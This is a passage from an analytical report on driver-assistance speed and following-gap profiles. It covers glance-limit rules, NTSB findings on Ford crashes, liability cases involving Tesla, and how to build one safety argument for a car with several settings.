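The European Union requires new cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not an assistance system is on. The rule covers only gazes well below the windscreen, such as at the driver's lap. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds of such a gaze at 50 km/h or above, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h.

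The time limit drops from 6 seconds to 3.5 in a single step at 50 km/h. A car covers about 82 metres within the limit at 49 km/h, and about 49 metres at 50 km/h. Above that speed the limit stays the same, so the distance grows, to 102 metres in Calm and 132 in Fast. Mütze objects to the longer limit at lower speeds because people drive at those speeds on streets with cyclists and children.

A manufacturer may also let this warning switch itself off while a driver-assistance system with its own monitoring is active. UN Regulation 171 then sets the limit at 5 seconds, so a driver looking at their lap on a motorway may get a later warning with the assistance on than with it off. According to Mütze, the drafters got 5 seconds by adding the EU rule's normal 3.5 seconds to the extra 1.5 it allows in exceptional conditions. But the UN rule is stricter in that it also covers glances at the dashboard,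 where many drivers mount a phone.

If the driver keeps looking away, the UN rule requires a stronger warning by 8 seconds and an instruction to take control by 13 seconds. By 18 seconds, the car must begin to stop itself. These times apply at any speed above 10 km/h, so in the Fast setting the car would travel about 190 metres before the first warning and 680 metres before it had to begin stopping.

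Euro NCAP awards points for earlier warnings, and manufacturers follow its protocol voluntarily. It covers three kinds of distraction:

- A long glance, meaning one look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds.
- Repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30.
- Phone use, including a phone on the driver's knee and, for extra points, one held near the top of the steering wheel.

The protocol also rewards cars that trigger collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver isn't looking. Drivers in Horrey and Wickens's study lost half a second after a long glance, so that minimum recovers less than half the delay. A car with this function may also silence distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged one.

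| | One long glance | Repeated short glances | Does the limit change with speed? | Does it change with the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | 3.5 s, or 6 s below 50 km/h | No limit | Once, at 50 km/h | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 s | Manufacturer must have a strategy | No | No |
| Euro NCAP | 3 to 4 s | 10 s in 30 s | No | No |

When the invented car is on a highway, Calm and Fast therefore have the same limits under all three. The UN rule does have a general requirement that drivers be able to control the system's actions, allowing for reaction time, and it lists driver monitoring as one way to meet it. An approval authority could use this requirement to demand shorter limits for a faster profile, but the rule gives no figures for them.

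One part of the UN rule does apply to speed offsets, though indirectly. A car may exceed the usual cornering limit of 3 m/s² only if it is travelling at or below the speed limit and isn't warning the driver about inattention. A car that uses an offset to exceed the speed limit therefore loses this allowance. Regulators could write monitoring limits in the same way, allowing only shorter glances away from the road when the car is above the speed limit.

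Rules on hands are moving in the opposite direction, with a draft revision of Regulation 171 that would let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), UNECE's working party adopted the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. Norway's representative welcomed its better driver monitoring but feared that hands-free driving would bring these systems too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's chair replied that the revisions were meant to add new uses, and the working party's chair invited delegations to send safety data.

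A related proposal would let cars drop the request to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026)). On a 65 mph road, this would allow hands-free driving in Normal, which drives at 115 km/h, but not in Fast, which drives at 136. But on a 55 mph road, Fast drives at 115 km/h and would stay hands-free while exceeding the speed limit by 30 per cent, because the 130 km/h threshold doesn't change with the road's speed limit.

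### What Ford's camera missed

The NTSB found several weaknesses in the driver monitoring in the two Fords. The most serious was that any look at the road lasting 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the time looking elsewhere without ever getting a warning.

The driver in San Antonio came close to this pattern. In the last five seconds he looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

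His crash also shows that a limit on single glances achieves little on its own. The stopped Honda was clearly visible from about 400 metres away, and at that distance the formula would have allowed him a glance of almost 8 seconds. His last three glances at the screen each lasted less than 2 seconds, but he never looked at the road long enough to recognise the danger.

The camera did trigger alerts for longer glances, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The glances behind the two alerts add up to at least 10 seconds within half a minute, which is Euro NCAP's limit for repeated distraction. At the second alert he was about 270 metres from the Honda and needed about 130 metres to stop. A warning then could have been enough for him to stop in time, but he seems to have cleared the alert by looking up briefly, then gone back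 to the screen.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different gap in driver monitoring. Investigators put a test driver in another Mach-E, matched the seat and steering wheel to the crash driver's position, and had him look at markers on the windscreen and at a phone held on top of the wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The camera is mounted on the steering column and can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

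Ford's system also kept the same glance limit in the Philadelphia work zone, even though the lanes there were narrower. The NTSB considers this a missed opportunity, because the car could have adapted to the more difficult road.

In April 2026, the NTSB asked Ford to make driver monitoring in its new vehicles warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction, and time its alerts to limit how long drivers look away. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. None of these recommendations ties the limits on looking away to the speed or following gap the driver chooses.

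A manufacturer should not relax phone alerts just because the road is quiet. Doing so would suit drivers, and there are fewer conflicts with fewer cars nearby, but traffic was sparse in San Antonio, and a stopped car on a quiet road is the hazard for which the invented car's software relies most on the driver. Light traffic also tends to allow higher speeds, so if anything, phone alerts should get stricter as the car speeds up on an emptier road.

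Detecting a handheld phone matters more when drivers don't have to hold the wheel. Six days after RDW approved Tesla's system, Mütze asked the agency in ETSC's letter *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) how the system responds when a driver is holding a phone, how reliably it detects one, and how much hands-free driving slows reactions. Any manufacturer offering hands-free driving in a fast profile needs to answer the same questions in its safety case.

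### How drivers adapt

Drivers tend to pay less attention as they get used to assistance. Mütze cites two 2021 studies of this. Reagan and colleagues found that the longer people used such a system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. Dunn and colleagues found that experienced users were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the assistance on as when driving manually.

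More recent studies suggest that a system's design affects how much drivers do besides driving. NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, in which a manufacturer's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, led to considerably more secondary activity than its older one. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable doing so also reported more non-driving activities.

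Alerts also become routine. In a 2025 study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues, drivers using a hands-required system received a first warning to hold the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers warned this often may learn to touch the wheel when prompted, which they can do without looking up.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to make alerts stricter. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) warns that a system that can't distinguish a glance at a mirror from one at a nearby screen has to apply the same three-second limit to both, and will annoy drivers with extra alerts. The company sells driver monitoring, so it has an interest in promoting more accurate cameras, but the reasoning is sound. If a driver looks away 300 times an hour and the camera wrongly times 1 per cent of those glances as too long,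 the driver gets three false alerts an hour. A shorter limit will probably produce more, because more glances fall close to it.

Annoyed drivers may try to fool the monitor or switch the system off. Fooling the monitor is clearly worse than having a looser limit, so a manufacturer should test for tricks such as weights on the wheel, as IIHS does in its ratings. Switching the system off is less of a concern because drivers then have to steer and control the speed themselves, and the studies above suggest that they will be less distracted than before.

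More fundamentally, a camera measures where the driver's eyes point and can't measure what the driver has understood. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that a driver may look ahead while thinking about something else, and will then be unready to act. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues that found drivers can see a hazard coming and still wait for the car to deal with it. Limiting glances away from the road doesn't help with either problem.

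An experiment by Halin and colleagues suggests that drivers don't adjust their use of driver assistance when they are preoccupied. In a simulator, 29 people each drove the same route six times and could turn adaptive cruise control on or off. On three of the drives, they had to add two-digit numbers aloud. They used cruise control less in complex traffic, but the sums had no significant effect on how much they used it. The study did not test driving profiles, and its cruise control did not steer. Still, a manufacturer shouldn't assume that preoccupied drivers will choose a calmer setting.

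Monitoring is still worthwhile, although this objection limits what it can contribute. A driver looking at the road may miss a stopped car, but one reading a message almost certainly will. The safety case should therefore treat compliance with the glance limit as necessary for a timely response, and separately measure how often compliant drivers respond in time.

Fast's higher speed doesn't seem to justify less monitoring, even though it may make drivers more alert. Halin and colleagues note that having too little to do impairs performance, as does having too much, and drivers do seem to take shorter glances as speed rises. But Fast gives the driver hardly anything more to do, since the software still steers and controls the speed. Drivers would have to shorten their longest glances by two thirds to make up for the higher speed. In the IIHS data, people also handled their phones more when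 speeding.

### Keeping the driver involved in steering

Another approach is to leave some of the steering to the driver. Most lane-centring systems hold the car firmly in the middle of the lane, and a driver who wants to move slightly to one side has to overcome the motor. With shared steering, the driver needs less force. NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that this makes lane-keeping less precise but keeps drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel that the car is not holding the lane perfectly, so they are less inclined to let it steer unattended.

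Shared steering keeps drivers engaged only while they are holding the wheel. Ford's system stayed on when drivers made small steering corrections, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. A manufacturer has to choose between offering hands-free driving and keeping drivers engaged through shared steering.

Shared steering suits Normal better than Fast. At 84.5 mph, a small steering error carries the car sideways sooner, so imprecise lane-keeping is a hazard. A hand on the wheel may help a driver steer around an obstacle, but it doesn't shorten the stopping distance. Shared steering works best alongside a glance limit.

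### A monitoring rule for each profile

The original Fast profile, with its 30 per cent offset, has no workable glance limit. The formula allows 1.1 seconds on a dry road with a good view. NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car screens allow glances of up to 2 seconds, so a driver could exceed Fast's limit while using a screen that meets the guidelines. An alert at 1.1 seconds would sound so often that drivers would ignore it, and a later alert would leave the driver too little time to stop. The manufacturer should either withdraw this version of Fast from all drivers or not rely on the driver to prevent this kind of crash in its safety case.

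The milder replacement for Fast, with a 13 per cent offset and a 1.2-second gap, is easier to monitor. The rules below assume a sight distance of 200 metres, a dry road and a driver who has just taken a long glance away from the road and so responds more slowly, in 2.0 seconds.

| | Calm | Normal | Replacement for Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 mph | 71.5 mph | 73.5 mph |
| First warning after one glance of | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | 1.7 s |
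| Warning after repeated glances totalling, in any 30 s | 10 s | 7 s | 6 s |
| Hands | May be off the wheel | On the wheel | On the wheel |
| After two warnings in ten minutes | Hands on the wheel until the next start | Calm until the next start | Calm until the next start |

The limits for single glances come from the formula. The limits for repeated glances start from Euro NCAP's 10 seconds and shrink roughly in proportion, a judgement the manufacturer would have to test. A limit of 1.7 seconds will still trigger alerts for some ordinary glances at a screen, so the car could disable messages and entertainment on the centre screen in that profile. If drivers still find the alerts intolerable, the manufacturer can reduce the offset. With a 2-second limit, the formula supports an offset of about 10 per cent.

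Euro NCAP doesn't let drivers adjust the sensitivity of driver monitoring, but switching from Normal to Calm would lengthen the single-glance limit. Calm's limit is therefore shorter than any in the European rules and ratings, and the other profiles have even shorter limits.

Some conditions should override the profile. In a work zone, on a wet road or where the driver can't see far ahead, the car should return to Calm and warn after 2 seconds or less. If sunglasses or glare stop the camera from tracking the driver's eyes, the car should return to Calm and require hands on the wheel, because it can no longer enforce the limits that the faster profiles need. The car should also delay an automatic lane change until the driver has looked at the road.

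When the car withdraws a profile, it should keep steering, since an inattentive driver may not be ready to take over. It can first lengthen the gap to the car ahead, then slow gently. Going from 73.5 to 65 mph at 1 m/s² takes about 4 seconds. A single warning shouldn't trigger the withdrawal, because the camera may have been wrong, but two within ten minutes are better evidence of inattention. If a driver in Calm ignores the warnings until the car stops itself, the lockout should begin after that one stop, although UN Regulation 171 permits one such stop without a lockout.

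An alert should also end only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. According to NTSB, Euro NCAP uses this condition to reset its count of repeated glances. In San Antonio, it might have mattered more than any change of profile. The alert 8 seconds before the crash would have kept sounding through the driver's last brief glances unless he had first looked ahead for two seconds. If he had done so immediately, he would have had the Honda in view with about 200 metres left to stop.

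## Dividing responsibility between driver and manufacturer

Driver monitoring can get a driver to look at the road, but it can't give the driver more time to respond than the profile leaves. In the invented car's Fast profile, even a driver who never looks away will usually hit a braking car ahead if the software fails to respond, and someone has to be held responsible for that crash.

Dividing responsibility between driver and manufacturer is partly a legal question about who pays damages or a fine. It is also an engineering question, because a safety case can rely on the driver to deal with a hazard only if drivers are able to. Regulators, courts and carmakers often use "responsible" in both senses, which makes their disagreements look simpler than they are.

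### Three positions

The simplest position is that the driver is responsible for everything, whatever the setting. Estonian and Danish officials used this argument to defend approving a speed offset, and NHTSA used similar words when it asked Tesla about Mad Max. Tesla relies on it in court. Before the trial over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, the company said the cause was "a distracted driver" (Fortune, 2025). The position has advantages, because traffic police need one identifiable person to hold to account, and the driver chose the setting and can switch the system off. Swiss guidance from the accident-prevention body BFU (2025) gives the driver of any Level 2 car the same duties: constant attention, hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.

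A second position is that the manufacturer's share of responsibility grows as a setting reduces the driver's chance to intervene. NTSB's report on the two Ford crashes supports this. NTSB concluded that expecting drivers to weigh a system's limitations while choosing to speed is not an effective strategy. A Ford driver would have needed to know about the 65 mph threshold for stationary vehicles, which the owner's manual left out. NTSB did not excuse the drivers, and it investigates causes rather than deciding liability.

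The strictest position is that the manufacturer has broken the law whenever a setting makes the car do so. Few people state it that directly, though the Swedish Transport Administration comes closest in its objection to Tesla's speed offset.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, argue that the law should treat driving software as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and should hold the manufacturer responsible if the software drives negligently. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), their article, addresses cases where a person and a computer share the driving.

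This standard would be fairly easy to apply to profiles. A careful person doesn't follow one second behind another car at 84.5 mph in a 65 mph zone, so Fast would breach the duty whenever it drove as designed. Calm probably would not. A court could reach that result by comparing the car's driving with a person's, without deciding whether engineers could have designed the software differently. Dividing the blame is difficult when the human was also negligent, but a court could obviously measure how much time the setting leaves the human to react.

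### NHTSA's question about supervision

NHTSA opened an investigation on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most of the reports concern cars that entered a junction against a red light or moved into an opposing lane. In some of the red-light incidents, the car had first come to a complete stop. NHTSA had six reports of red-light crashes, four with injuries. Several red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Some of the lane incidents seem to have left the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

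The document begins from the position that the driver is "fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic law. Because supervision is the driver's job, NHTSA's investigation will focus on whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". It will look at what warning drivers got and whether they had enough time to respond.

A driver can have a legal duty to supervise and still be driving a defective car, if the car acts in ways that make supervision impossible. NHTSA therefore holds the driver responsible for traffic offences but leaves open whether the manufacturer is responsible for a defect. Anyone who cites only the driver's responsibility as proof that a setting is the driver's problem leaves out the possible defect, which the agency set out to investigate.

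The investigation fits some settings better than others. A driver who selects a 30 per cent offset expects the car to speed, so speeding is hardly an unexpected action. But the test of "adequate time" would apply to Fast, because its following gap is shorter than most drivers' response time. Profiles without a stated speed, such as Tesla's current American ones, fall somewhere in between, because the driver expects a faster car but can't know how fast it will go. NHTSA does not list speeding among the behaviours it names, although it may consider other violations if evidence of them turns up.

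More than a year after opening its investigation into whether FSD can forestall supervision, NHTSA seems to have published no answer. It sent Tesla detailed questions on 3 December 2025, with answers due on 19 January. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline for two of them to 13 April because Tesla had so much data to review. Since then, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or upgraded it from a preliminary evaluation to the next stage, an engineering analysis. A separate investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, has reached that stage.

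### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

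McGee was at fault in several ways. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph speed limit. He was also using Autopilot on a two-lane road, although Tesla's instructions limited it to divided highways without cross traffic. In the three months he had owned the car, the system had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, including once on that drive. Each lockout ended as soon as he shifted into Park and back into Drive.

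The court let the jury consider two design defects, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, and it arguably did too little to make sure they were paying attention. An expert for the plaintiffs said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

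In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent to blame, rejecting the company's argument that the driver was entirely at fault (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)*, 2025). Its share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

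Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of all three states have backed the company. They want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver "primarily responsible". The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make these systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor can refile it.

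The fullest argument for Tesla's side is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which several other industry groups joined. It argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by steering and accelerating, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said the Model S lacked a restriction on where Autopilot would work, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The brief replies that none of these was standard at the time and that the extra braking would have caused false alarms. It also warns that if adding one safety technology makes a company liable for leaving out others, companies will add fewer.

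McGee reached 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, not by choosing a driving profile. The verdict shows that a jury can put most of the blame on a reckless driver and still hold the manufacturer liable for not restricting how people use the system. It is unclear how a jury would divide the blame if the software had been holding 62 mph in a 45 mph zone because the driver had picked a fast profile. Tesla could not then use its argument about the accelerator, but it could argue instead that the driver had asked for that speed.

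Two Florida rules that the Chamber cites would make a fast profile harder to defend than a 2019 Model S. The first judges a design by the state of the art when the company made the car. Camera monitoring may have been unusual in 2019, but Ford and Tesla both use it now, so a manufacturer would struggle to call it unusual in 2026. The second, the risk-utility test, asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A plaintiff suing over Fast could point to Calm, which is on the same menu. The manufacturer would then have to argue that Fast is useful enough to justify the difference in risk.

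The Chamber's warning about innovation is somewhat persuasive for emergency braking, where a company might hesitate to offer a useful but imperfect feature. It is much less persuasive for a speed offset, which isn't a safety technology. A company worried about liability for the Fast setting can remove it and keep everything else.

In 2023, a jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on (Fortune (2023)). Little can be learned from the verdict about how settings affect responsibility, because the jury may have doubted that Autopilot was driving at all.

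### Speeding tickets and the Texas crash

Police have so far fined the driver. In Parker, Colorado, officers stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver's excuse became the title of TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*. The police released the video and commented that "driver assistance technology does not replace the driver". Lambert's stop in Quebec also ended in a ticket.

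These cases support the driver-only position for traffic offences. A speed limit is easy to enforce against a supervising driver, who can see the speedometer and slow down. But an officer writing a ticket doesn't investigate whether the software is defective, and the ticket doesn't settle who would have paid damages if the car had hit someone. It is also unclear which profile the Colorado driver had selected, or whether the driver was pressing the accelerator.

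A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" the driver-assistance system (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating.

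The case for blaming the driver is stronger for an override than for a setting, because the driver presses the pedal at that moment, on that road. Someone who selected Fast last week may not be thinking about it when the car ahead brakes. The Texas finding is therefore little help in deciding who should answer for a speed that the software chose. It also leaves open whether the car should have limited the acceleration, a design question much like the ones in Benavides.

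### What Germany agreed with Tesla

Germany's talks with Tesla in September 2026 covered both a speed offset and liability. *Bundesregierung für Tesla-Fahrassistent* (Krüger, 2026), published in the newspaper taz, reported that Elon Musk spoke with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger, on 9 September. The details come from the ministry's answer to a parliamentary question, summarised in *Teslas Fahrassistent* (Hesse, 2026). The offset is capped at 10 per cent, and responsibility for driving stays entirely with the driver.

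Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that, as part of the same agreement, Tesla offered the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" to make clear that drivers remain fully responsible. The ministry accepted the 10 per cent excess over the speed limit because slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow. According to Herger, the supervising driver sets the excess manually. This makes it easier to present the speeding as the driver's act.

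This arrangement resembles the driver-only position with a cap added, but the cap makes sense only if what a manufacturer offers affects the risk, whoever pays the fine. If the driver were responsible for everything, the ministry would have had little reason to negotiate the size of the offset.

The agreement also leaves ordinary liability law in place. In Germany the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for the harm it causes at every level of automation. Product liability for a supervised system depends largely on what the manufacturer leads users to expect, unless the manufacturer could have prevented misplaced trust through the design. A more modest name helps Tesla manage users' expectations, but it doesn't help a driver who understands the system perfectly and has too little time to react.

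### When a setting breaks the law

The argument for treating the software's traffic violations as the manufacturer's own acts rests mostly on Tesla's 2022 recall over rolling stops. Drivers had chosen a driving profile that included rolling stops, so the offence would have been theirs if only drivers were responsible, but Tesla still recalled the software.

When a car has no driver, speeding by its software can itself be the alleged defect. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and lists no crashes. The allegation is backed by three links to videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the same behaviour would be a defect in a driverless car, having a supervising driver excuses it only when that driver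 is able to correct it.

Three kinds of violation need different answers:

- The driver picks a number, such as 10 per cent over the limit, and the car keeps to it. The driver knew what would happen and should pay the fine. The manufacturer still has to justify offering that number.
- The driver picks a vague profile and the car chooses the speed. This seems to be what happened to Lambert in Quebec. He could have braked, but he had not asked for that speed, so the manufacturer bears much more of the responsibility.
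- The car breaks the law in a way that nobody selected, such as entering a junction on red. This is the manufacturer's act, even if police fine the driver.

The strict version of this position goes too far for small offsets. Few people would say that the makers of ordinary cruise control commit an offence each time a driver speeds with it. The strict version also doesn't cover the worst hazard in the Fast setting, the one-second gap, which might be dangerous even on a road where 84.5 mph was legal. The time a setting leaves the driver is therefore a better general test than legality, though legality should also limit what a manufacturer may offer.

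### A responsibility table for the invented car

The table below uses that test to show whether the driver counts as a backup for three hazards on the 65 mph highway. In each, the software does something wrong or fails to act. The manufacturer is always responsible for the underlying fault or design limit.

Suppose the menu gives each profile's speed offset, gap and type of lane change, and the manual tells drivers to watch the road because the car may not brake for every vehicle. Like Ford's manual, it omits the 65 mph threshold for stationary vehicles. As before, the times are for an attentive driver who responds in 1.5 seconds, brakes on a dry road and can see 160 metres ahead.

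| Hazard and profile | Could an attentive driver prevent harm in time? | Was the driver told? | Who carries the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, Calm | Yes, with 1.9 s to spare | Yes, in general terms | Driver |
| Stopped car, Normal | Yes, with 1.2 s to spare | Not about the threshold | Both |
| Stopped car, Fast | Barely, with no time to spare | Not about the threshold | Manufacturer |
| Car ahead brakes hard, Calm | Yes, with 0.5 s to spare | Yes, in general terms | Driver |
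| Car ahead brakes hard, Normal | Barely, with no time to spare | Told the gap, not what it means | Manufacturer |
| Car ahead brakes hard, Fast | No, 0.5 s too late | Told the gap, not what it means | Manufacturer |
| Unsafe lane change, Calm | Yes, by not confirming it | Yes | Driver |
| Unsafe lane change, Normal or Fast | Only with enough notice | Told that changes are automatic | Driver if there is enough notice, otherwise manufacturer |

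If an attentive driver doesn't have enough time to react, the manufacturer is responsible for the risk, even if it gave a clear warning, because the warning doesn't give the driver more time. If the driver has enough time and knows what to watch for, the driver is responsible. If the driver has enough time but the manufacturer has withheld important information, they share responsibility.

If the manufacturer carries the risk, the safety case has to show that the software and emergency braking are good enough without the driver's help. Even if the driver carries the risk, the manufacturer has to monitor the driver's attention and show that most drivers respond in time.

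Some entries could easily change. If the car ahead can brake harder than the invented car can on worn tyres, even Calm's gap is slightly too short, and the manufacturer becomes responsible for that hazard too. Stating the 65 mph threshold in the menu would let the manufacturer assign the stopped-car hazard in Normal to the driver, as long as people read it. For lane changes, the design matters more than the information given to drivers. If the car starts to move one second after it first signals, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can't stop it, which is the kind of problem NHTSA is investigating.

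The milder replacement for Fast gives the driver more time to respond to a stopped car. At 73.5 mph the driver has 2.5 seconds, so the driver and manufacturer share responsibility for that hazard. But the 1.2-second following gap is still shorter than the driver's response time, so the manufacturer alone is responsible for the hard-braking hazard. A company can defend the claim that the driver is fully responsible fairly well for Calm, but it can't defend it at all for Fast.

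### Whether this rewards reckless choices

Suppose two drivers, one in Calm and the other in Fast, are looking at their phones when the car ahead brakes hard and the software fails. The table assigns the Calm crash to the driver and the Fast crash to the manufacturer, so the driver who made the riskier choice seems to bear less responsibility. The Chamber similarly complains that the Benavides verdict punishes Tesla for what a reckless driver did.

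Part of the answer is that the table sets out only whom the safety case may rely on, while a court dividing blame can consider much more. It can count the choice of Fast against the driver, along with the phone. McGee still bore most of the blame. A larger share for the manufacturer also doesn't necessarily mean that the driver pays less, because faster crashes do more harm. Suppose the Calm crash causes $1 million of damage and the driver bears 90 per cent, while the Fast crash causes $3 million and the driver bears 60 per cent. The driver in Fast owes $1.8 million, twice as much as the driver in Calm. The driver also pays any speeding fines.

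Who gets hurt also matters. Benavides Leon was standing beside a parked car and had not chosen any setting. A driver who selects Fast may be entitled to accept a greater risk to themselves, but not on behalf of the people in the car ahead. If the manufacturer could avoid all liability with a confirmation message, those people would depend on the driver's insurance for compensation, and the manufacturer would have little reason to make the profile safer.

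Incentives for drivers seem a smaller worry. Drivers are in the car themselves, so hardly any will choose a more dangerous profile just because the manufacturer might pay part of the damages. The manufacturer makes one decision for all the cars it sells and bears none of the physical risk, so liability probably influences its decisions more than drivers' decisions.

The objection is right about conduct that no setting invites. Drinking, fitting a weight to the wheel to fool the monitor, and flooring the accelerator should all count heavily against the driver in any profile. The table doesn't resolve one uncomfortable case, in which a driver using a phone crashes in Fast but even an attentive driver would have crashed. The phone may then have made no difference, and a court could find it hard to say that the distraction caused the harm. The manufacturer would pay more because its profile was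 so demanding that attention was no help. That may feel unfair to the company, but it can avoid the situation by lengthening the gap.

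## Writing one argument for a system with many settings

The invented car's safety case may rely on the driver to respond to hard braking ahead in the Calm profile, but in Fast it has to rely on the software alone. The car has one safety case, so the manufacturer needs an argument that holds whichever profile the driver picks.

### How engineers draw a safety argument

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British non-profit body, publishes the definition in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). These are its main elements:

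| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that is true or false | The driver can stop in time when the car ahead brakes hard |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the one above | Argue over each profile |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Simulator trials of driver response |
| Context | Rounded box | Information that limits a goal's scope | Profile: Calm |
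| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left unproved | The driver is sober |

Solid arrows run from each goal down to its support, and hollow arrows link the goal to its context. A small diamond marks a goal that has no support yet. The notation makes an argument easier to check, but SCSC points out that it does not make the argument true.

Engineers record a setting in the diagram as context. If an engineer changes "Profile: Calm" to "Profile: Fast" in the example, the wording of the goal stays the same, but the driver now has 1.0 second instead of 2.0 and the claim becomes false. Context applies to everything beneath the goal, so simulator trials run with a 2.0-second gap no longer support the goal. If the engineer leaves the context out, the goal is true in one profile and false in another.

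In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) call this semantic variability and distinguish it from structural variability, where a goal applies only to some configurations. For example, the goal "the driver can stop an automatic lane change" does not apply to Calm, which never starts one. In their formal version, evidence supports a goal only if the goal's claim holds in every permitted configuration to which the goal applies. Manufacturers can try to meet that condition in three ways.

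### Arguing from the worst setting

The easiest way to cover every setting with one argument is to find the least favourable setting, show that the car is acceptably safe there, and apply that result to the others. Regulators already accept similar reasoning in simple cases. UNECE treats a car that lacks some optional assistance features as the same vehicle type as one that has them all. RDW left its approval document unchanged when Tesla's highest speed offset fell from 50 to 10 per cent.

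For every hazard and every available setting, the engineers have to show that

risk(setting) ≤ risk(worst setting)

This is true if risk keeps rising towards the worst setting, even if it rises unevenly. For example, the invented car's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph, so the risk jumps at that speed, but a successful test above 65 mph can still cover the speeds below it. The argument fails if a milder setting carries more risk than the one the engineers tested.

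That can easily happen when a milder setting also requires less of the driver. The monitoring rules proposed for the invented car let drivers take their hands off the wheel in Calm, but not in Normal or in revised Fast, the milder replacement for Fast (13 per cent offset, 1.2-second gap). Suppose a fault straightens the steering on a bend with a radius of 900 metres, when the car is about 0.85 metres from the lane line. After *t* seconds, a car at speed *v* has drifted outwards by about *v*²*t*²/(2 × 900). The driver's correction times below are assumptions.

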